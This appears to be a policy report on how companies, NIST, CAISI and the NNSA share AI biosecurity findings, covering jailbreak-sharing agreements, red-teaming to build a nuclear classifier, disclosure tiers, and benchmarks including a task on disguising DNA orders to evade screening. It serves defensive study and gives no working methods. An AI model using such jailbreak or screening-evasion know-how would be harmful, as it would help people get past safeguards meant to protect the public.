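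The consortium has little documented output. For its first ten months, NIST reported the chemical and biological takeaways, along with findings on assessments of safeguards against misuse and on a template organisations could use to voluntarily share how they manage AI risks. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that its activities have been unclear since it began. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether members did useful work that shaped NIST's guidelines.

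Open membership is not to blame for all of this. The consortium also had little money, and the long pause began soon after a change of government. But the record does not support the case for openness either. Although the member list confirms the consortium's breadth, wide use and public trust depend on publication, and NIST has published almost nothing.

Organizations can apply to join the consortium, but most of its work is closed to the public. In 2023, NIST promised that this work would be "open and transparent". The October 2026 joining instructions repeat most of that sentence but leave out those words, and NIST now offers the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes only to members. The consortium has too many members to keep a secret, yet it publishes too little for anyone else to use. NIST could easily fix the second problem by publishing each group's goals, a summary of its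 meetings and any result that is safe to release.

### A change of government

The word "safety" began to disappear from the consortium's documents more than a year before NIST changed the name. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, criticised NIST for sending the AI Safety Institute's research partners new instructions that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and prioritised reducing "ideological bias". Smith called the change short-sighted because the previous agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in what models produce. The same month, Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, described the tension between the president's directives and NIST's long-guarded reputation for staying out of politics.

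NIST said the 2026 renaming was meant to broaden its support for AI research and reflect the consortium's larger goals. Its formal notice (NIST, 2026) cited President Trump's January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI and the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called on NIST to convene the consortium to develop measurements that "promote the development of AI". The expanded mission also includes promoting the use of American AI technology. FedScoop saw the new name as part of a continuing move away from safety, and MeriTalk (2026) noted that the word "safety" had been removed from CAISI's name a year earlier.

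NIST has kept changing the consortium's vocabulary. By October 2026, it had replaced "AI" in its joining instructions with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. NIST's list of skills for applicants no longer includes red-teaming or fairness, but it does include security vulnerabilities.

The consortium's work has changed less than its vocabulary. In May 2026, NIST wrote that "some" of the earlier work would continue, and in July that "much" of it would. The AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk management framework, but the BENGAL group, which aims to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts, still covers misinformation. The chemical and biological group also returned, probably because both administrations have treated weapons risks as a matter of national security. Biosecurity researchers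 therefore have less reason to worry about the new name than researchers who study discrimination.

Giving a consortium a political mission is risky, however, because promoting American technology can conflict with measuring its faults. If a task group found that American models were more useful to a weapon-maker than foreign ones, its convener would have a reason to delay the result. There is no public evidence that this has happened in the consortium, but so few records are published that outsiders would struggle to detect it.

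Biden's administration gave the consortium political direction before Trump's did. Officials wrote in the 2023 call for members that the project served the priorities of Biden's executive order. Both presidents were entitled to set the priorities of a public agency, and voters can hold an elected government accountable for its choices, unlike a club of companies. But NIST can revise the consortium's activities whenever government priorities change, and its announcement required existing members to sign an amendment accepting the new terms. A university that disagrees can refuse to sign, but it has no vote on the agenda.

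The pause may have done more harm than the change of name. Researchers need to repeat tests on successive models to see whether the danger is growing, and developers released several generations of models during the 20 months between the Maryland meeting and the planned restart. A biosecurity group that wants its work to survive the next election would benefit from publishing its methods early and keeping copies of its non-sensitive tests at several member institutions, so that others can continue the measurements if NIST stops.

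## Confidential exchange between rival companies and with governments

The most useful result a test can produce is a method that reliably gets dangerous help from a particular model. Other developers need to hear about such a method quickly, because it may work on their models too, but an attacker who heard about it could use it at once. Members of an open body such as the NIST consortium therefore cannot safely discuss these methods, though they can safely discuss how to write a good test.

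Companies and governments have reasons besides danger to keep such a finding quiet. A description of how someone got past a filter may contain trade secrets about how the filter works, and rivals can learn from a report on an unreleased model how far its developer has got. Competition law makes company lawyers cautious, because rivals that exchange information about future products can end up coordinating what they sell and when. Governments classify much of what they know about attackers, so the law may forbid officials from telling a company why its model's answer is alarming.

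Export controls add to the difficulty. Rebecca Hersman, now at GovAI, once directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. Her *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) explains that these controls prohibit companies and governments from sharing information that could help spread weapons. A laboratory that passes on a controlled finding risks civil and criminal penalties, so its safest course is to say nothing, even if the recipient only wants to repair a safeguard.

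These obstacles need different remedies. A company can remove trade secrets from a report and use a contract to limit what a competitor does with the rest, but a contract cannot make dangerous information harmless after it leaks.

### An agreement among competitors

The companies that launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 asked it to set up trusted, secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. The Forum named an executive director, Chris Meserole, that October. All its members signed an agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling what they could exchange, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary and concentrates on risks to national security and public safety, including CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It covers three kinds of information:

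- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who might be responsible, the route of attack and the technical traces it leaves.
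- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop CBRN weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

The Forum had already tried a simpler kind of exchange. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum arranged notice and preliminary briefings for researchers at the other firms.

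Suppose one member's testers find a way of rewording forbidden questions that gets past the company's filters. The company confirms that the finding is a vulnerability covered by the agreement and sends it through the Forum's confidential channel. Safeguard teams at the other companies try the method on their own models and repair any filters that fail. They may also use it to write a new test or to create training examples that address the vulnerability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all of them for safety or security and none for making a product more capable.

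Limits on how companies may use shared information are easier to write than to enforce. A jailbreak has little commercial value to the company that receives it. But a researcher who learns that a rival's unreleased model can plan a difficult experiment cannot forget it, and may start working towards the same capability. Companies therefore probably share jailbreaks more readily than findings about dangerous capabilities, although those findings matter more for judging how close AI is to making weapons easier to produce.

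The Frontier Model Forum has a small budget for this work. Its *Annual Report* puts operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The Forum spent 55% to 61% of its money on programmes in those years. Most of its six board members work on policy or public affairs at their companies, so the Forum relies on the companies' own specialists for technical knowledge.

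The AI Safety Fund, a separate $12 million initiative, also has money from philanthropists. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. The Forum has run the fund directly since its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was closing. Even a test built for wide use can be hard to share. Nemesys Insights used a grant from the fund to write about 1,000 prompts for testing models on bacterial threats, but had to wait for an information hazard review before releasing them.

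### What a year of sharing produced

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under the agreement. Members had also used the agreement to write guidance on prompts that could serve either research or misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and to assemble datasets for testing how models respond to them. In May, the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

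Neither account gives the number of reports or describes any case. Outsiders cannot tell how many jailbreaks were collected, whether every company contributed or some only received reports, how long warnings took to arrive, whether any concerned biology, or what companies changed as a result. The Forum could publish much of this without revealing anything dangerous. For example, it could give the number of reports in each category, the typical delay between discovery and sharing, and the proportion of reports that led to a fix.

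According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies share information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of another company's model in breach of its terms of service. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, so the public has some interest in preventing this. But the companies would want to stop foreign competitors from copying their models even if copying posed no danger. The case suggests that the Forum works when sharing information serves both commercial interests and security, but it is weak evidence of whether a company would report an embarrassing discovery about its own model.

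Membership also limits what the exchange can achieve. In May 2026 it included only the Forum's six member companies, not xAI or the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. A jailbreak that works on a member's model may also work on theirs, but their engineers would not receive the warning. The Forum intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to build channels to governments as needed.

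### Who sees a biological test result

Companies also have to decide how much to tell the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes three levels of disclosure, drawn from discussions among the Forum's members and outside experts. The levels are meant to limit information hazards and attention hazards, which arise when a report alerts people to a form of misuse they had not considered. The paper recommends that testers share information more widely only when they are highly confident that this is safe.

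Suppose testers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners work out why a culture of baker's yeast has stopped growing. They chose yeast because it is safe, but the same kind of troubleshooting matters in more worrying laboratory work.

| Tier | Who may see it | General contents | In the yeast study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: public | Everyone | Research question, broad methods, participants' background, models tested, main findings, limitations | AI raised beginners' success rate from 40% to 55%; the number of beginners and their training; one sample task |
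| 2: trusted networks | Selected researchers, other developers, government agencies, key suppliers | Full threat model, detailed methods, interpretation of results, ways of enhancing the model | Which step of a harmful project the yeast task stands for; the instructions and software tools the testers gave the chatbot |
| 3: private | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, security agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets | Any wording that defeats the chatbot's safeguards; the unpublished tasks |

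The sorting can change with the results. If a tester accidentally finds a phrase that switches off the chatbot's refusals on every subject, the phrase belongs in Tier 3, and the tester should send it to the developer immediately. Testers may tell trusted networks that a chatbot has such a flaw, as long as they do not identify the chatbot or reveal the phrase. They may share the details more widely after the developer has fixed the flaw, or after a set period (the Forum suggests 12 months as an example).

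The Forum's advice on whether to name a flawed model is inconsistent. In one passage, it recommends naming a model that is publicly available, so that outside security experts can help fix it. In another, it recommends withholding the name of any model whose flaw could significantly increase biological risk. A tester who found such a flaw in a publicly available model could not follow both recommendations.

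A graded scheme is still better than publishing everything or nothing, and most of Tier 1 is what a careful scientist would want to read. But the Forum mixes commercial reasons for secrecy with safety reasons. Tier 2 includes some methods that are too hazardous to publish and others that are proprietary, and a company may keep training data private for either reason. Readers of a thin report cannot tell whether the company withheld details for safety or commercial reasons. The company could make this clear by marking each omission as hazardous or commercial.

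Experts who discussed the scheme disagreed most clearly about whether testers should publish their elicitation methods. Many wanted them published because others need them to interpret and repeat the results, but the group did not reach a consensus and put the details in Tier 2. The Forum suggests that testers might publish the hours they spent or the general approach they took. They should publish at least that much, because a model's failure to show a capability means little if readers don't know how testers tried to elicit it.

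Some experts also argued for greater openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check the claim and the evidence should reveal little of use to an attacker. But if a model crosses a danger threshold, the testers may publish little beyond the overall risk level. Each approach is reasonable, but the public then gets the least evidence about the most dangerous models. If testers normally name a model and leave the name out only when they find a serious flaw, an attacker can also infer from a missing name that there is a flaw to look for. A company could prevent this inference by publishing every model's name after the same delay, whatever the result.

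### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident response and incident reporting, which people often confuse with it. Suppose a developer discovers that a user has got past its filters and obtained detailed help with a dangerous experiment. In incident response, the developer immediately suspends the account, closes the gap and works out what the user learned, perhaps with outside investigators. In incident reporting, it formally notifies an authority, usually because a law requires this when an event meets set criteria. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which the developer warns others about the trick and hears about tricks they have found, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

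In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that governments should keep information sharing between companies separate from legally required reporting. If telling a competitor about a near miss created a legal duty to report it, companies would tell their competitors less. The Forum also warns that very short deadlines would produce unreliable reports, and that an agency flooded with trivial incidents could overlook a serious one. An agency may also lack the staff to act on the reports it receives.

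These are sensible points, but the Forum's members benefit from the conclusion. They want near misses and early warnings to go mainly through voluntary channels, and their own channel does not yet include governments. Officials would hear of a near miss only if the company chose to tell them. Lawmakers could instead remove the disincentive by basing the duty to report on the event itself. A company would then have to make the same report whether or not it had told its rivals.

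### Testing agreements with the US government

Companies can warn one another about jailbreaks without government help, but they often cannot tell whether a model's answer would bring someone closer to a weapon. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists what only the federal government can provide, including classified intelligence, expertise in CBRN defence and secure computing.

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These let it receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

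On 5 May 2026 its successor, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson confirmed that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Each of the five companies deals with CAISI directly, so Microsoft does not have to show Google an unreleased model to have the government test it.

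Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. This lets testers study what the model itself can do, as Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* explains. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not say how many concerned biology or what they found.

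The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters because test questions can themselves reveal secrets. For example, a government scientist might know that a particular mistake ruins most attempts to make a certain weapon. The best test would ask the model to find that mistake, but typing the question into a company's ordinary service would expose the secret to people without security clearances.

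If a company's engineers lack security clearances, officials might be able to tell them only that the model gave a worrying answer, which doesn't help them much in deciding what to block. Weaknesses in safeguards are easier to discuss. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to scores from the company's classifiers, the programs that flag harmful content, so testers could use them to refine their attacks. The two sides were in daily contact at critical times, and Anthropic found that long collaboration uncovered more complex flaws than single evaluations did.

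CAISI draws on other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024. According to MeriTalk, its first members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. They included the National Security Agency, ten national laboratories and the federal cybersecurity agency.

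The members of TRAINS agreed to develop tests, assess risks and do red-teaming together, on subjects from chemical and biological security to conventional military capabilities. TRAINS can therefore have a weapons physicist, an intelligence analyst and a medical researcher examine the same model, which few companies could arrange on their own. Its members are all public bodies, so officials can discuss one developer's secrets without a competitor present.

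Companies must trust CAISI with a great deal under this arrangement. It sees the unreleased models of five competitors, and in 2026 NIST said the agreements should also help the government understand the state of international AI competition. CAISI's leadership has also been unsettled. Axios reported that Chris Fall became director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the post after four days. A company that trusts the current officials may still worry about who will have access to its secrets next year.

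Secrecy can also favour companies that already have access. In September 2026, Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that campaigners from the left and right wanted the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Large companies had seen the framework, but open-source developers had largely been left out. In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the Federation of American Scientists makes a related criticism of Executive Order 14409, which provides for classified benchmarking. It points out that the order's "trusted partner" status has no established criteria, and proposes that NIST publish some. The government has good reason to hide test questions that reveal how to make a weapon, but much less reason to hide the rules on who gets tested and who counts as trusted.

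### A nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, found a way to use secret knowledge without handing it over. In August 2025 they announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they built it:

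1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
2. The agency used what it learned to write a list of warning signs, at a level of classification that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Using example prompts from the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some harmful and some harmless.
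5. The NNSA checked the classifier's verdicts, and Anthropic refined it and repeated the process.

Anthropic and the NNSA had to work together on the classifier because Anthropic did not know which questions would reveal a serious weapons effort, while the NNSA had no access to Claude's traffic and could not build a filter into the product. The artificial prompts let them check the classifier without sharing users' conversations with the government or classified files with Anthropic.

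In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its verdicts were correct. Its only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed. These made up 3.8% of all verdicts, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). The share in real conversations about nuclear subjects is surely far lower.

The mix of prompts matters because only harmless ones can raise a false alarm. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts, which suggests that only about 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms on 80 prompts, the classifier could still wrongly flag as many as 3.7% of harmless conversations, at the usual 95% confidence level.

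The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on some of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but Anthropic did not publish a detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to calculate without knowing how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

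Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that competing developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. The Forum now has a group on nuclear risks that aims to develop shared threat models, tests and protective measures, according to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*.

A biological classifier would be harder to build than a nuclear one. The US government has controlled nuclear weapons research since the 1940s, so the NNSA knows which details are secret, and few civilians need to ask about them. Much of the knowledge needed to misuse biology is in published papers, and many thousands of scientists ask legitimate questions that resemble an attacker's. A list of warning signs would help, but the classifier would probably also need information about who was asking.

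### What cybersecurity can teach

Companies in sectors such as banking and electricity warn one another about cyberattacks through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). The AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to work with CAISI and the White House's cyber office to set up an AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, and would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government.

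Cybersecurity suits this kind of exchange. Attacks happen constantly, so members quickly learn whose warnings are useful. A bank can also share the web address an attacker used, and others can block it without learning how to build the attacker's software. If the attack exploited a flaw in a program, the program's maker can send every customer a fix.

Information about biological threats is harder to share usefully than information about cyber threats. Attempted biological attacks are rare, so a sharing centre would have few real cases to learn from. A useful warning may have to describe the dangerous idea itself, and nobody can protect the world's population from a new virus as quickly as a company can patch software. Sharing works best where AI misuse resembles ordinary cybercrime. For example, developers can exchange jailbreaks, signs of stolen accounts and patterns of suspicious use,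 much as banks exchange malicious web addresses. Findings about what a model can do with a pathogen need a smaller group and more secure systems.

Companies also want information from the government. Leaders from Anthropic and Google asked Congress to improve the channels between industry and federal agencies, according to Axios, and Anthropic's Logan Graham said the channels needed to be "good and quick and sensitive". *Beyond corporate promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that two-way sharing between companies and agencies is already well established, but acknowledges that some intelligence is too sensitive to pass on because it could expose a source or a method of spying.

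### The proposal for a fusion centre

Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center in which security-cleared company specialists and government analysts would combine what they know. Her proposal followed a dispute in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. Anthropic restored access at the end of the month. Hersman argues that the two sides made up the rules as they went along, and that they need a permanent channel before a similar crisis arises in biology.

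The centre would share threat intelligence, test models against classified information and advise on whether to release dangerous data. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and answers, and findings about their models' abilities, but not identifiable user records or proprietary information. Representatives of both sides would help govern the centre. It would begin with biology and have no role in law enforcement or in collecting foreign intelligence.

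Security clearances would be a practical problem. Hersman expects them to remain slow to obtain and limited to a small number of US citizens. Many AI researchers are not American, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. She therefore suggests using a core of cleared experts and tear lines, in which analysts write a less secret version of a report for wider circulation. The NNSA did something similar with its warning signs.

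The need is real, but the gap is narrower than Hersman suggests. She argues that existing bodies lack the classified systems and cleared staff for this work, but CAISI's agreements already support classified testing and TRAINS already includes the National Security Agency. The government still lacks a routine way to tell several companies what attackers are trying to do, and to compare that with what the companies see in their own traffic. *After Mythos*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence bring together information on AI risks, working with CAISI. That would probably be quicker than founding a new institution, but it would place the work closer to the intelligence agencies, which could make companies and their users more wary.

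In either case, the centre would need to protect privacy. Removing a name from a prompt does not always make it anonymous, because a scientist's question about an unpublished experiment may identify both the scientist and the laboratory. The centre should accept a prompt only when it has a specific reason to suspect misuse, and an independent inspector should check that it follows this rule.

Companies also want legal protection before they share more. Hersman's proposal covers several kinds, and some are easier to justify than others:

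- **Competition law.** US competition authorities stated in 2014 that well-designed information sharing need not break the law, and the Forum's members already exchange information under rules meant to comply with it. A new exemption therefore seems unnecessary. Companies could reduce the risk further by sending anonymised data to the centre instead of to one another.
- **Export controls.** The case for change is strongest here, because the present rules can punish a company for telling a responsible person about a danger. Hersman thinks that this may need new legislation. A narrow exemption could allow companies to send findings to named agencies and cleared specialists.
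- **Liability.** Hersman points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gave companies a safe harbour (protection from legal action) when they shared cyber threat information under its terms. A similar rule for AI should protect a company that passes on a warning in good faith. It should not protect the company from claims over harm that its model had already caused.
- **Use by regulators.** Hersman wants firewalls to stop the government from using shared information to punish companies. Without them, a company that remembers June 2026 may hesitate to report a jailbreak. But a complete barrier would leave officials unable to act on the most serious warnings. If a company reported that its model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, the government would have to be free to respond. The law could instead forbid penalties for the act of reporting, while allowing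 officials to deal with the danger and to punish a company that had concealed it.

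## Shared tests and comparable results

Organisations that cannot exchange jailbreaks or classified files can still share tests built from harmless material. Shared tests let rival developers, outside scientists and governments measure different models in the same way. In AI biosecurity, much of what collaborations have produced consists of such tests, trials with human volunteers, and rules for reporting the results.

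### How experts build a biological test

Specialists start by writing questions about practical work. Virologists wrote and reviewed the 279 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, two American non-profits, published in April 2025. The questions cover laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments, and 172 of them also require the test-taker to interpret an image. A developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the questions leave out openly hazardous material, so VCT measures knowledge that could help an attacker without asking about an attack.

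The authors then choose an answer format. SecureBio recommends showing the test-taker between four and ten statements and asking them to pick out every true one. Guessing adds little to a score in this format, because someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

A model's score means little without a human baseline, the score people get on the same questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that SecureBio's experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question on such tests and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. On VCT they averaged 22.2%. The questions are hard, the time was short, and a single wrong choice loses all credit for a question. When a developer reports that its model beat the experts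 on VCT, the model is being compared with people who got nearly four in five questions wrong.

Test authors often keep some or all of their questions private so that models cannot train on them. This also stops people from looking up the answers. Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions from eight tests, and a few participants found the full text of questions from two public tests online. The researchers ended data collection early for one of those two tests.

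Secrecy also makes a score harder to interpret. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the set required simple recall or reasoning and planning. One example, with any dangerous detail removed, would have shown this without compromising the test.

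Once a test is ready, developers can run it on each new model. In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported results on some version of VCT, a measure that none of the three rivals controlled. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model at the time outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% when SecureBio tested it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had reached about 52% by April 2026. Scores can still rise, but beating the experts no longer distinguishes one leading model from another.

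### From answering questions to using tools

VCT tests what a model knows, but models now also work as agents that write and run software. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, present a test of what such agents can do in biology. SecureBio built it with Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and released it in June 2026. It has three tasks:

- **Fragment Design:** design short pieces of DNA that a manufacturer could make and a laboratory could join together.
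- **Screening Evasion:** disguise such pieces so that the safety checks DNA manufacturers run on orders do not recognise them.
- **Liquid Handling Robot:** write the code that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA.

All three are steps on one possible route to obtaining a dangerous DNA sequence, though they do not cover the whole route. Testing connected steps is more informative than testing unrelated ones, because failure at one step would stop an attacker who depended on the agent. A computer program marks the answers, so testers can repeat the test quickly on each new model.

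For the human baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists who had a doctorate or similar industry experience, as well as at least two years of Python programming. They earned $200 per completed task. On average they scored 33% on Fragment Design, 22% on Screening Evasion and 20% on the robot task. They spent 175 hours on about 36 submissions, close to the limit of five hours per submission. Many probably ran out of time, so their scores understate what an expert could do in a free week.

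The AI agents beat the median expert on every task. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on Fragment Design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got perfect scores on the robot task. Agents did worst on Screening Evasion, which has no published method to follow. Three of the newest models, GPT-5.4 and the two Claude 4.6 models, refused that task every time, although Liu and colleagues had worded it to hide its purpose. For those models, the test measured a safeguard and didn't show whether they could do the task. A developer can run the same task with refusals switched off, which is one reason a shared test is more useful when developers take part.

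Liu and colleagues also checked whether success on a computer carried over to a real robot. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote the code, and a person loaded it and passed back any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts, which is good evidence that the computer task measures something real. But three attempts are too few to estimate the model's reliability. A model that succeeds only 40% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about one time in 16.

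### The laboratory trial

Most laboratory work still depends on people, and the trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public attempt to measure how much AI helps them. It found no significant benefit for novices. Few studies in this field have involved so many organisations. Active Site ran the trial with grants from the Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Staff from all six of the Forum's member companies helped design and run it, as did people from SecureBio, RAND and Johns Hopkins University.

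The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included materials they did not need. Those with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off.

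Companies had an interest in a reassuring result, so the trial's safeguards against influence matter. The researchers registered the main outcome before the start and finalised the analysis plan before anyone knew which participants had used AI. An independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who assessed samples did not know who had produced them. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. A board without funders would have been better, although the trial's registration would have made it hard to withhold the result unnoticed.

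The main outcome was completing three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

AI looks more useful when partial progress is counted. Of the participants with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and 21 of them were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the others. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated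 that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 probably helped a little and very probably did not triple a novice's chances.

### Why high scores did not become laboratory success

The study by Zhang and colleagues, of Scale AI and SecureBio, makes one explanation less convincing, namely that novices did not know how to use models that had scored well on VCT and similar tests. The study also gave novices AI models from mid-2025, but set them work on a computer.

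| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Scale AI and SecureBio | Active Site |
| Novices | 10 without a science background for the written tests, 47 with one for coding tasks | 153, mostly undergraduates |
| AI models | Included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 |
| Measure | Share of VCT questions answered correctly | Share of people completing three laboratory tasks |
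| Without AI | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| With AI | 27.7% | 5.2% |

On VCT, novices with AI scored more than five times as high as those without it, and higher than the experts. On most of the tests, the best model working alone did better than people using AI, so people did not use the models perfectly. But poor use explains only part of the gap, because the novices still benefited greatly from the models. The comparison is rough because the written tests relied on ten people, and some of the study's participants had experience writing instructions for AI models.

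A more important difference is that the writer of a test question has already done part of the work. Each VCT question describes the problem in an expert's vocabulary and includes the relevant facts. Participants in the laboratory had to notice that something was wrong, decide which details mattered, describe them to a model, judge its answer and carry it out by hand. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to do this, whereas a trained scientist can spot a bad suggestion and ask a better question.

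The computer-based study also suggests that some of the gain from AI comes from finding the right information. In a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and there was no real difference between the scores of those without AI (58%) and those with it (53%). This is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, but it fits the idea that AI helps beginners most when they don't know where to look.

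A high score therefore does not show that a beginner could do the work. Nor does the trial show that the tests are useless, because the two measure different things. A developer can run VCT on a new model in a day, while the trial took eight weeks and its results appeared six months later, when newer models had replaced the ones it studied. It makes sense to test every model with benchmarks and repeat the trial from time to time, with the same tasks, to learn how much laboratory performance improves as scores rise. Only one trial of this size has been done so far, so nobody can yet estimate that relationship.

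A consortium would be well suited to repeating the trial. A single developer has little reason to pay for a trial that covers its competitors' models, and a university would struggle to get access to versions of those models without safety classifiers.

### When two results are comparable

The table above puts two percentages side by side that measure different things. Readers do this constantly with AI models, often without noticing. Comparability means that a difference between two results reflects a difference between the things tested. Four things have to match:

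- **The system:** the model itself, together with its safeguards and any tools it can use.
- **The settings:** for example, reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.
- **The procedure:** the questions, the number of attempts, the answer format and the marking.
- **The quantity measured:** for example, the share of questions a model gets right, or how much it improves a person's performance.

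NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* adds that lowering a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can change its score, but evaluators do not always report the setting.

Suppose two evaluators test the same model, each using their own set of 100 questions about laboratory work. One reports a score of 40% and the other 52%. A reader who saw only the scores could conclude that one evaluator had tested a more dangerous model.

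Chance could explain the difference. Each set of 100 questions is a sample of all the questions the evaluator might have asked, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For the difference between the two scores, it is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

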